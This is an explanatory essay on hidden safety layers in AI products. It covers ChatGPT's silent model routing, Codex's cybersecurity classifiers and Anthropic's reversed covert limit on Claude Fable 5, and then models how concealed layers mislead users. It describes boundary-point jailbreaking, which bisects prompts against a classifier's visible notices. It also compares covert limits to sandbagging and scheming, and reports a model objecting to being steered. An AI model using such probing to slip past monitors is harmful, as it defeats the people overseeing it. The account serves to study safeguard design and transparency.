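OpenAI seems to have recognised the second problem within weeks. Diana (2025) started a forum discussion, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, about GPT-4o's fiction, which had apparently become flat and evasive since about 9 October. Another participant quoted an OpenAI help page that described a "Used GPT-5" note under some replies. The page warned that a model's references to itself "can be mistaken or generic" and told users to trust the note instead. A third participant reported that the note was hidden behind a small icon on desktop computers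 and that the mobile app gave no sign of a switch. OpenAI's release notes of 3 October still told users that they could ask ChatGPT which model was answering.

Some participants in the discussion thought OpenAI was switching models to save money, because their own messages contained nothing sensitive. But they would have had the same experience if a filter had flagged those messages by mistake. Diana's test prompt asked for a character dealing with guilt, which a distress classifier might well flag, but Diana did not record which model wrote each reply, so those examples are also hard to interpret.

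Paying customers objected to the routing itself as well as the errors. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn it off, and quoted one who called the model menu "basically UI theater".

OpenAI had a reasonable case for preferring GPT-5 in a crisis. It asked clinicians to compare a version of GPT-5 updated that October with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide, 42 per cent fewer where the user seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and 39 per cent fewer on other serious mental health problems. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, and OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. They support giving a suicidal person GPT-5's answer, but they don't show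 how many harmless messages the router switched or how much worse those replies were, and most of the complaints were about harmless messages.

OpenAI has since changed the system. On 3 October 2025 it updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to respond better to distress. It then began sending sensitive messages to that model instead of to the reasoning models if the user had selected GPT-5's automatic mode or a model that doesn't reason. Users can no longer be switched away from GPT-4o during a conversation, because OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

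OpenAI has also added layers that depend on who the user is and what they wrote before. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a system that estimates whether someone is under 18 and, if so, gives them a more restricted ChatGPT. When unsure, the system treats the person as a minor, and an adult has to verify their age to get the full version. OpenAI was in the early stages of introducing this when it released GPT-5.2. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and consults when it detects a serious safety concern. A message that looks harmless on its own may now get a more guarded reply because of something the user wrote in another chat.

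### Security requests in Codex

The same problem is harder in computer security, because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a model to write, run and correct code over many steps. When OpenAI released a new model for it on 5 February 2026, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) disclosed that requests with signs of elevated cyber risk "may be automatically routed" to GPT-5.2, which the company considered less capable.

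According to the model's system card, a report on its abilities, risks and safeguards, the monitoring began with a fast classifier that checked whether a message concerned cybersecurity. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 90 per cent of such messages. Flagged messages went to a slower model that reasoned about the content and assigned it a risk category.

Using two stages makes the rarity of dangerous requests less of a problem. Suppose that a million requests include 20,000 about cybersecurity, of which 200 are dangerous. The dangerous ones are one in 5,000 of the total but one in 100 of the cybersecurity requests. If the first stage picks out the cybersecurity requests accurately, the slower model only has to sort that smaller set, where dangerous requests are much more common.

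Even so, false alarms were common in testing. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI found that the second stage caught 77.8 per cent of the user prompts it should have caught, but that only 37.1 per cent of the prompts it flagged were correctly flagged. For the model's own responses, the figures were 88.8 and 24.1 per cent. Flags on live traffic could be more accurate, because most requests are easier to classify, or less accurate, because dangerous ones are probably rarer. OpenAI said it had chosen to catch more dangerous content even though this would sometimes obstruct low-risk work. Hired testers who spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the monitor missed still found 132 examples.

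A classifier can also flag a request correctly when the person making it means no harm. OpenAI's category of "high risk dual use" requests includes scanning large numbers of systems and searching for vulnerabilities, which security teams do to protect their own networks. The classifier labels the request, which often doesn't show who is making it or why. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for cyber* that its monitors might affect legitimate security work while it calibrated them, and it offered fuller access to people who verified their identity.

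*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, describes how a subscriber noticed on 12 February that Codex had become much slower and felt different. They switched on Codex's logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering, but there was no reason in the log. The most likely reason is the cybersecurity check, although the subscriber later said the switching had returned after they verified their identity. OpenAI had disclosed in its launch announcement a week earlier that this could happen, but a general warning doesn't help someone work out why a particular session has gone wrong. With a coding agent, the delay can do harm because a weaker model may edit many files before anyone thinks to check the logs.

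A participant in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted what appears to be a statement from the company that it planned to add rerouting notices to every version of Codex, with a link to the verification process.

OpenAI handles flagged security requests differently in its API. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its most capable cybersecurity models as of November 2026, the company may temporarily suspend access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy", so the developer knows at once which policy caused it. If a developer doesn't attach a separate identifier to each end user's requests, OpenAI may suspend the developer's whole organization. If the cleaning shop ran its assistant on one of these models without identifiers, one customer's requests about hacking could shut the assistant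 down for everyone.

### Fallback with a notice

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a fallback to another model, and for most purposes people were notified when the fallback was used. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but it has extra classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development, as well as attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. According to the system card as revised on 11 June (Anthropic, 2026), when one of these classifiers fires, the latest model in the Opus series answers instead, which at that time was Claude Opus 4.8.

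| Where the request comes from | What happens to it | How people can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps | The latest Opus model answers | A notice tells the user which model handled it |
| The API, by default | Anthropic blocks it | The response gives the developer a reason and a category |
| The API, if the developer opts in | A designated fallback model answers | The response records the fallback |
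| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and users can't change this | The session emits an event |

The API's default protects developers who have tested their product on one model. They may get a refusal, which they must write software to handle, but they won't get an answer from a model they haven't agreed to use. App users can't choose whether another model answers. They learn about each switch as it happens, which ChatGPT's users in September 2025 often did not. As the card describes it, the app's notice identifies the model but not the subject that triggered the classifier, while a developer gets a category. The event in the last row helps a person only if the interface displays it.

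Telling users that a different model answered does not make the classifiers more accurate. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, and promised to improve precision afterwards. A student with a harmless question about viruses could therefore still get the weaker model. But the student would know that Opus had written the answer and would not blame Fable for its faults. They could also reword the question and see whether the notice disappeared. The main drawback of telling people is that someone trying to make a weapon could do the same.

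The revised card's list of changes shows that Anthropic added frontier AI development to this scheme late, to replace limits it had originally meant to keep invisible.

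## Why did Anthropic hide a limit on Claude Fable 5, and did its reasons hold?

Anthropic abandoned the invisible limits less than two days after it released Claude Fable 5. The episode is unusually well documented because the company had announced the limits itself and later explained why it had hidden them.

### From launch to apology

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch post listed three subjects on which classifiers would hand a request to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic promised in the post to tell users whenever this happened. It described a fourth subject only in the model's 319-page system card, on page 13 according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

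The fourth subject was the development of frontier large language models, meaning the most capable ones. Anthropic gave three examples: pretraining pipelines, which feed text to a model in the first and longest stage of its training; distributed training infrastructure, which splits that training among many machines; and machine-learning accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted most of it, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced it in full.

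Fable 5 would still answer requests in this category itself, with no notice to the user. Anthropic would make it less effective through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, though the passage did not specify which of these was in use. For example, an engineer who asked how to divide a training run among 500 chips might get a plan that worked but left many of the chips idle, and nothing in the reply would show that Fable could do better.

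Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The share could be much larger for those organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and each of them sent an average amount, the limits would affect 30 per cent of their traffic (0.03 ÷ 0.1). Companies that build models probably send far more than average, which would lower the figure. The estimate does not include how many of the flagged requests really concerned frontier development.

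Anthropic had therefore disclosed that the layer existed and part of what it did, but had ruled out telling users when it intervened. The launch post made this worse, because anyone who had read only the post would assume that Fable had answered at full capability if they saw no notice. For questions about building AI, that assumption was no longer safe.

That day, Anthropic explained why it had imposed the limit but not why it had hidden it. The company was worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards, although it was unsure how severe the danger was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and a technical limit would also restrain developers willing to break those terms. Elsewhere in its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, the same model without the extra classifiers,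 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. A smaller speed-up could still help a rival, but those findings weaken the case for imposing the limit before a better mechanism was ready.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a backlash began within hours and included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly available models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, almost none of the safety researchers its writer spoke to could tell whether their own work would trigger the limits, so they were very reluctant to use Fable.

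Late on Wednesday evening in California, Anthropic said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the apology Anthropic gave *Wired* and most of a longer statement from its developer account. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives". The company called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see which safeguards it has and why.

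A spokesperson added a different kind of reason in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The spokesperson said that the United States and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own chips. The article described the original limit as a switch to a less capable model, but the card had said that no such switch would happen.

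On 11 June, Anthropic rewrote the passage in the card and listed the changes at the front. The new version has no estimate of how much traffic the safeguard affects. Anthropic also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier safeguards, saying it was no longer relevant. The footnote was in a section on the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Anthropic had been assessing that risk while building a layer that would make Claude less useful to the same kind of developer.

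Users had little time to try the visible version. Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic said it was working to restore access.

### The model's reaction to the first version

Anthropic studies what it calls model welfare because it thinks its models might have experiences that matter morally. The card's welfare chapter has a short section on the hidden limits, and the company kept that section when it rewrote the rest.

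Early prototypes of the limits led to "apparent distress" in deployed copies of Mythos 5, because they made its reasoning fail repeatedly. Anthropic compared this to "answer thrashing", a pattern it had recorded in an earlier model. It then tracked signs of distress in the model's behaviour and internal activations. By those measures, the version of the limits it launched caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without them.

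The company also gave Claude models internal documents about the plan and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised "various concerns", which Anthropic did not list, though it wrote that it had resolved the central ones by launch. In *Fable and Mythos* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to clues in the rest of the chapter. He reports that the model, in interviews, objected to steering for purposes other than safety and research, and asked Anthropic to extend its welfare process to modifications made while the model is running. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had received a direct warning. Mythos 5 still expressed some concerns about the visible fallback but preferred it to the first version.

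Answers like these are weak evidence about what, if anything, a model experiences. Mythos 5's responses repeatedly included requests that Anthropic not take its self-reports at face value. The reasoning failures matter whether or not the model experiences anything. Anthropic wanted a layer that would make the model worse at one kind of work without affecting the rest, but its first attempts disrupted the model's reasoning badly enough to look like distress. The company reports that it solved the problem, but a user who got an incoherent answer about training software would have had no way to check.

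### What a notice gives away

The claim that people can probe visible safeguards is sound. Suppose someone has one request that triggers the fallback notice and a similar one that doesn't. They can write a version halfway between the two, see whether the notice appears, and repeat with the half where the result changes. Ten attempts shrink the gap about a thousandfold (2¹⁰) and reveal almost exactly which detail triggers the classifier. Real requests don't lie along a neat line, but automated attacks exploit the same signal. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that repeatedly alters prompts according to whether a classifier flagged the last attempt. The method found prompts that worked generally against Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

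A hidden limit gives the attacker no sign that it is active. They have to judge from the answer itself, and good models sometimes give bad answers anyway. If Fable's code worked 80 per cent of the time at full strength and 60 per cent of the time when limited, an attacker would need about 80 runs with the limit and 80 without to tell them apart with the confidence that researchers usually require. Each step of the search then takes dozens of runs instead of one. These percentages are invented, but hiding the limit does increase the number of runs needed.

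How long this would hold off a well-funded company is less certain. One reader of the LessWrong post argued that Chinese developers would work out the pattern within hours and then treat a weakened answer like an open refusal. Another replied that someone who had never seen the model's full-strength work on AI research might not recognise a weakened version. The reply is somewhat persuasive because only vetted partners could use Mythos 5, so most outsiders had nothing to compare with Fable.

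A footnote in the same post raises a harder problem for Anthropic. If hiding a safeguard makes it so much harder to beat, why did the company announce the fallback for cybersecurity and biology, where a successful attack could do more immediate harm? Anthropic's statement contains an unflattering answer. A visible safeguard has to be robust, and the one for AI development wasn't ready, so secrecy let the company launch without waiting for it. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert concluded that a company that can't meet its safety targets should delay the model's release.

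### Whether hiding a limit spares innocent users

Anthropic's second argument follows from the first. If people can find the edge of a visible classifier, the provider has to extend the classifier well beyond the requests it wants to stop, which blocks more harmless ones. Mowshowitz developed this point in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card* (2026), the most detailed sympathetic account of the decision. On this reading, Anthropic hid the limit to affect as few people as possible.

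In its full statement, which frb1 shared in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic said it expected the visible version to cause more false alarms and asked for patience while it improved its classifiers. Complaints that fit this warning soon followed. A reader of the LessWrong post was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. A reader of Lambert's newsletter triggered a classifier by asking why few researchers had followed up a little-known paper from 2012. These anecdotes can't show how much the rate of false alarms rose, but neither request has much to do with building a frontier model.

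Both readers knew that a classifier had flagged them, so they could complain. Anthropic's statement listed several ways to do so, including a feedback command in its coding tool and an appeal form for developers. Under the original plan, users could not have reported false alarms because they would not have known about them. Anthropic could still have had staff review a sample of flagged requests, but reviewers often can't tell a request's purpose from its text. Only the company could have tested the claim of "very few false positives", and it would have had to do so without users' complaints, which had been one of its best sources of corrections for earlier classifiers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that the limits could have spread to new subjects without anyone outside the company noticing.

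A false alarm also harms users more when they aren't notified, because they believe that an answer Anthropic deliberately made worse is the best Fable can do.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had counted only the people whose requests it weakened and had forgotten everyone else who would wonder about theirs. In a million requests, the hidden limit would affect about 300. Mowshowitz assumed that people would worry about 3 per cent of their requests, which makes 30,000 suspect answers, or a hundred for each one Anthropic weakened. If a visible limit had to catch ten times as many requests to be equally secure, it would affect 3,000, and people would have no reason to doubt the other 997,000. Nobody measured the 3 per cent, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic meant well but still concluded that secrecy failed by Anthropic's own standard.

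Distillation is a better candidate for covert treatment. A company that wants to train its own model on Claude's answers may collect hundreds of thousands of them. If Anthropic labels every fallback, the company can discard the answers from Opus and keep the ones from Fable, whereas answers that Anthropic quietly weakens end up in the training data, and the company has to find them. Few ordinary users send that many requests, so fewer of them would be affected by mistake. The exceptions include researchers who run large tests, who would publish scores for a weakened model that nobody else was using. Anthropic evidently wasn't persuaded by the case for secrecy, because distillation was one of the three subjects on which it gave notice from the first day.

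### Weakened answers in honest work

Someone who is openly refused can rephrase the request, appeal, use another company's model or do the work by hand, but someone who doesn't know about a limit has no reason to try any of these. Lambert wrote after the reversal that the silent manipulation had reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have. He still disliked the restriction, but he could now test Fable in his own work, find out where it was limited, and plan around that.

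The damage can also spread beyond the person who asked. Suppose a university team has a new method for splitting training among machines and asks Fable to write the code. The request triggers the limit, the code runs slowly, and the team reports that the method doesn't help. Other researchers then drop a good idea because of an intervention that none of them knew about. Anthropic had said that Claude would still respond helpfully, and it never announced that it would insert errors, but it did say that it would limit effectiveness. In research, a result that is worse than it should be can be as misleading as a wrong one. Researchers who test AI models had a similar problem. Someone who replied to Anthropic's statement pointed out that a visible fallback would at last let testers sort their results by which model had produced them.

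Much AI safety research is close to the work Anthropic was targeting, because it often involves training models, changing how they are trained, or examining their internal computations. A hidden limit meant to slow dangerous development could therefore also slow research into making that development safer, without the researchers knowing.

On launch day, Lambert made a broader charge in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, calling a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned". *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* compares the limit to two behaviors that worry AI safety researchers: scheming, in which a model appears to cooperate while pursuing its own aims, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs below its ability. A user of Fable with the limit active would also see an apparently willing assistant doing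 less than it could, although the company, rather than the model, caused it.

A scheming model has escaped its developer's control, whereas the limited Fable was doing what its developer intended. Lambert's phrase understates this difference. Calling Fable "misaligned" is fair if the word means that the model works against its user's interests, but not if it means that training has gone wrong. The comparison is still useful because the user is in the same position in both cases, and a company that asks people to watch for sandbagging makes their task harder by building sandbagging into its own model.

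Mowshowitz responded to this kind of criticism by arguing that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, for example by training models to avoid sexual content, so the dispute is only about degree. But a restriction that comes from training normally applies to everyone who uses the model, and testers can measure it. Particular requests triggered the limits on Fable, so a researcher could test the model on ordinary programming, find it excellent, and then rely on that result in the one area where it didn't hold.

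### Who gains from the limit

The people whose work Anthropic limited included its competitors. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, criticized this policy in a thread that Willison (2026) quoted. He argued that if the leading laboratory wanted to slow AI's improvement of itself, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then "by definition" not advance, and the leader wouldn't gain power over the rest. Howard said Anthropic was doing the opposite. He added that he didn't want a slowdown himself and was checking whether Anthropic's conduct matched its reasoning.

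Howard's claim isn't true by definition, because rivals with access to the leader's best model could overtake the leader and move the frontier, and the leader could keep advancing with older tools. But Howard is right on the narrower point that a company that restrains others and not itself is protecting its lead, whatever else it is doing, and can't present the measure simply as a slowdown.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said the affair "massively and profoundly" strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. That is a plausible prediction about what people will believe, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic acted for that reason. Lambert came closer to evidence by pointing out that Anthropic had used open classifiers for its other safety concerns but a hidden mechanism for the one that affected its commercial position.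 He asked why there was no classifier for AI research as well. Anthropic later explained that it had no robust classifier ready and didn't want to delay the launch. This accounts for the same facts, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since a quick launch also has commercial value.

Outsiders can't determine Anthropic's motive, and a policy can serve both a company's interests and the public's. Mowshowitz thought it legitimate for Anthropic not to want its product used to build competing models, and the company said that terms prohibiting this are standard in the industry. However, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the consumer terms are broad. They forbid using Claude to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models", and read literally, that could cover a student's class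 project.

Most of these objections concern the restriction itself, which Anthropic kept. Willison wrote that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that concentrating these capabilities in a few hands slows science, including AI research aimed at cancer and Alzheimer's disease. A visible notice doesn't answer either objection, but it does let the people affected see where the restriction applies. When a provider limits its competitors in secret, it alone decides what counts as competition, and nobody else can check whether it has applied its rule fairly.

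### A secret that everyone knew about

Anthropic's form of secrecy depended on a high level of trust. It disclosed in the system card that some answers about AI development would be worse than they looked, but it did not notify users when the limit applied, so no one could tell which answers were affected. Even people far outside the target group had reason to doubt an answer and no way to resolve that doubt. Many online commenters were confident that the true rate was well above 0.03 per cent.

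Anthropic could have avoided this for a time by saying nothing. But a former employee, a leaked document or an unexplained pattern in the results could have exposed the layer, and users would then have had to ask what else the company had concealed and whether its other notices were reliable. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the limit. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced an intervention of this kind. The disclosure also allowed critics to object before the limit had been running for long.

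Anthropic could have restricted this work without misleading anyone. Mowshowitz suggested banning accounts, removing people's access to Fable, or approving trusted customers individually. Lambert wanted Anthropic to give academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards. Either kind of approval would require the company to put effort into checking who its customers are and to judge who counts as a legitimate researcher, but applicants would at least know the decision. Anthropic already planned, similarly, to give vetted biologists access to Mythos 5's capabilities in their field.

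Withdrawing the limit also didn't end the suspicion. Users could see the new notices but couldn't confirm that the hidden version was gone, and Mowshowitz noted that some people didn't trust Anthropic to have stopped.

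## How do hidden layers distort people's predictions?

Users of Claude Fable 5 at least knew that a hidden limit existed. Operators often know less, but they still have to decide which tasks to give a system, how to word a request and how far to trust the answer. These decisions depend on knowing where the system fails, or what *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the "boundaries of its errors". People find those boundaries by noticing which requests succeed and which fail. If a hidden layer moves a boundary between one request and the next, even a careful observer can misjudge where it is.

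### A state the operator can't see

Let x be the operator's request and z the state of any intervention layers the operator can't see. In the simplest case, z is 1 when a layer intervenes and 0 when it doesn't. The system's answer depends on both x and z, but the operator learns only from the requests and answers.

Assume that 10 per cent of unaltered requests get a poor answer, and 80 per cent of altered ones do. If s is the share of requests that the layer alters, the overall share of poor answers is

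0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.7s

When the layer alters 30 per cent of someone's requests, 31 per cent of the answers they get are poor. They would have the same experience with a model that had no layer and failed 31 per cent of the time.

This matters more because z can depend on an account's history, the time of day or something the user wrote in another chat, and because providers change their layers. If z depended only on the wording of x and never changed, the operator could learn that questions about bleach get vague answers and treat that as one more quirk of the model. Even then, nobody tries every request, so people have to generalise from the ones they have tried, and the layer would mislead anyone who hadn't tried the requests that trigger it.

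### Success that doesn't carry over

Suppose an engineer gives a model 50 ordinary programming tasks and gets 45 good answers. They would reasonably expect about a 90 per cent chance of success on the next one. If that task involves training a large model and triggers a hidden limit, the chance is 20 per cent. The 45 successes all came from requests that did not trigger the limit (z = 0).

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) surveyed how people generalise from a model's answer to one question to its likely performance on another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections. Most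 randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so they increasingly chose pairs likely to produce one. A small language model trained on the results could predict fairly well when people would revise their estimates, which suggests that people generalise in consistent ways.

The researchers then compared those generalisations with how eight models actually performed. GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best for someone who would use a model whenever they thought it more than 50 per cent likely to be right. It came last for someone who demanded 99 per cent confidence, although the eight scores were close (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best). One large model correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football puzzle, then failed an almost identical one.

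Vafa and colleagues also explain how a more capable model can serve people worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But someone who sees it solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with single-variable ones, and get wrong answers that users of the simpler model avoid. A hidden limit is a deliberate gap of this sort. For example, an engineer may think that dividing a website's work among many machines is similar to dividing a training run among them, while a classifier treats the two quite differently.

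The survey is only indirect evidence about hidden layers. The gaps it studied came from the models themselves, which all date from the GPT-4 era or earlier, and no participant was dealing with a concealed layer.

More recent work shows that people carry beliefs about an AI system from one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI scripted to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. For every ten points higher that participants rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next, although the tasks had little in common.

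The researchers count any such carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict, since skill at one task is some evidence of skill at another when the same system does both. But the carry-over is risky when a layer treats the two tasks differently. Participants were also slow to correct themselves within each task. They moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. This was despite seeing the correct answer after every trial, which few operators do.

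Without that feedback, people may not notice that a system has got worse. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system for studying how people's trust follows an AI system's reliability, trust didn't change after 16 of the 25 episodes in which the AI got worse. Twenty-five episodes is a small sample, but experts and non-experts reacted alike. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) confirmed that people use a tool less after seeing it make more errors. It also proposes that they generalise from fewer observations when a tool behaves as they expected. If so, a hidden layer could do the most damage in an otherwise predictable system, because its users stop checking sooner.

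### How likely is it that a poor answer was altered?

Willison quoted Anthropic's estimate that the original limits on Fable 5 would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. That estimate and the assumed failure rates of 80 and 10 per cent together give the chance that a layer altered the request behind a given poor answer.

In a million requests, the layer alters 300, of which 240 get poor answers. Of the other 999,700, about 99,970 also get poor answers. So the chance is 240 out of 100,210, or about 0.24 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form, with s again standing for the share of requests the layer alters:

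P(altered, given a poor answer) = 0.8s / (0.8s + 0.1(1 − s))

For a customer picked at random, suspicion would therefore be wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. In an organisation where the layer alters 30 per cent of requests, though, 300 out of every 1,000 requests are altered. Of those, 240 get poor answers, compared with 70 of the 700 unaltered ones. The chance that a poor answer came from an altered request is then 240 out of 310, or about 77 per cent. A good answer doesn't rule out the layer, because it altered 60 of the 690 requests that got one.

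The 30 per cent figure comes from dividing 0.03 by 0.1, which is right only if the affected organisations send average volumes. If each sends v times the average, the share is 30 per cent divided by v.

| Volume per affected organisation, relative to the average (v) | Share of its requests altered | Chance that a poor answer was altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 92% |
| 1 | 30% | 77% |
| 3 | 10% | 47% |
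| 10 | 3% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 2% |

The lower rows may be more realistic because AI developers are probably heavy users. Anthropic's estimate is also consistent with fewer affected organisations, which would raise the share of altered requests in each, and with some altered requests outside those organisations, which would lower it.

The published average was therefore least useful to the people most affected. An engineer at one of those organisations who started from 0.03 per cent would dismiss the hidden limit as an explanation, even though it might have been the most likely one. The engineer would have needed their own organisation's rate to make a better estimate, and Anthropic didn't publish it.

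Under these assumptions, each poor answer the engineer gets multiplies the odds of an active layer by eight. If the layer is either on or off for a whole series of requests, and failures are otherwise independent, four poor answers in a row raise the probability from 0.03 per cent to about 55 per cent. But real failures aren't independent, because a model that is simply bad at a subject will also give four poor answers in a row. The run of failures is therefore much weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

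### Blaming something else

Someone who has never heard of a layer effectively gives it a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. They must therefore attribute the layer's effects to something else, such as the model, the wording or the person who wrote it.

Even without hidden layers, people find failures hard to explain. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which poor output could come from the prompt, randomness or the training data, with no obvious way to tell which. In another study they cite, non-experts tended to blame the model's limits when the prompt was at fault. People can check for randomness by sending the same prompt again, but when the researchers looked for signs that randomness surprised people, they found few conversations with a repeated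 prompt.

Their own study screened 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python that people had with a free chatbot in 2023 and 2024. In 450 of them, a user asked for something that required a feature the chatbot lacked, such as web access or the ability to run code. Some of these users may only have been experimenting. The chatbot explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations, and sometimes pretended to comply. The users' mistakes show that people can badly misunderstand a chatbot even when nobody has hidden a layer, so hidden layers can't explain every wrong belief about one.

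*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined how people respond to chatbots with dark patterns, which are behaviours that manipulate the user. A few participants accepted strange behaviour because they assumed "that's probably just how the LLM works". Others doubted their own judgement. Neither reaction leads people to look for an outside cause, so both make a hidden layer harder to discover.

The clearest evidence of misplaced blame comes from an older study of social media. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users recruited in and around Champaign, Illinois. An algorithm chose which of their friends' posts appeared in each user's News Feed. Twenty-five of the users (62.5 per cent) didn't know this and believed that every post appeared. When they missed one, they thought they had scrolled too fast or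 visited too rarely.

The researchers then showed each participant the posts that the algorithm had left out. Eleven of the unaware participants realised that they had misjudged friends whose posts never reached them. Seven had assumed that these friends didn't post. A few thought the friends had left Facebook, and some had concluded that a friend was deliberately not sharing posts with them because the two of them weren't close. These people had used the hidden algorithm's output to revise their beliefs about their friendships.

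Participants who had been on Facebook for years, had many friends or saw a smaller share of their friends' posts were no more likely to know about the algorithm. Those who knew tended to use the site more often and to have changed its settings, and 12 of the 15 had noticed that they saw far more from some friends than from others. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group also knew. Facebook showed managers how many people each post had reached, and these participants said the counts had made them suspect a filter. This fits the idea that partial information about a layer's effects can reveal its existence, although people who manage pages may already be more curious about such things.

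The Facebook study is fairly direct evidence about nondisclosure, because the researchers revealed a layer to people who hadn't known about it and recorded which of their beliefs turned out to be wrong. Its weaknesses are the small sample, the lack of a comparison group and the differences between a news feed and a language model. A layer may be even harder to notice in a chatbot, because users can't look up the answer the chatbot would have given without intervention, whereas Facebook's users could visit a friend's page and see the missing posts.

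### False lessons from changing the prompt

A disappointed user will often reword the request. Suppose two wordings are equally good, but a layer is active for the first attempt and inactive for the second. The chance that the first fails and the second succeeds is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. With no layer, it would be 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent. The layer therefore makes the user eight times as likely to credit the new wording with an improvement it didn't cause.

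Rewording a question sometimes helps, but for a reason the user can't guess. A customer using a cleaning shop's assistant might get a useless answer to a detailed question about bleach and ammonia, but a good answer to a vague one about "mixing cleaners", because only the detailed question triggered a classifier. The customer has avoided the filter but thinks the assistant answers short questions better, so they may later leave out details that would have improved its answers about stains.

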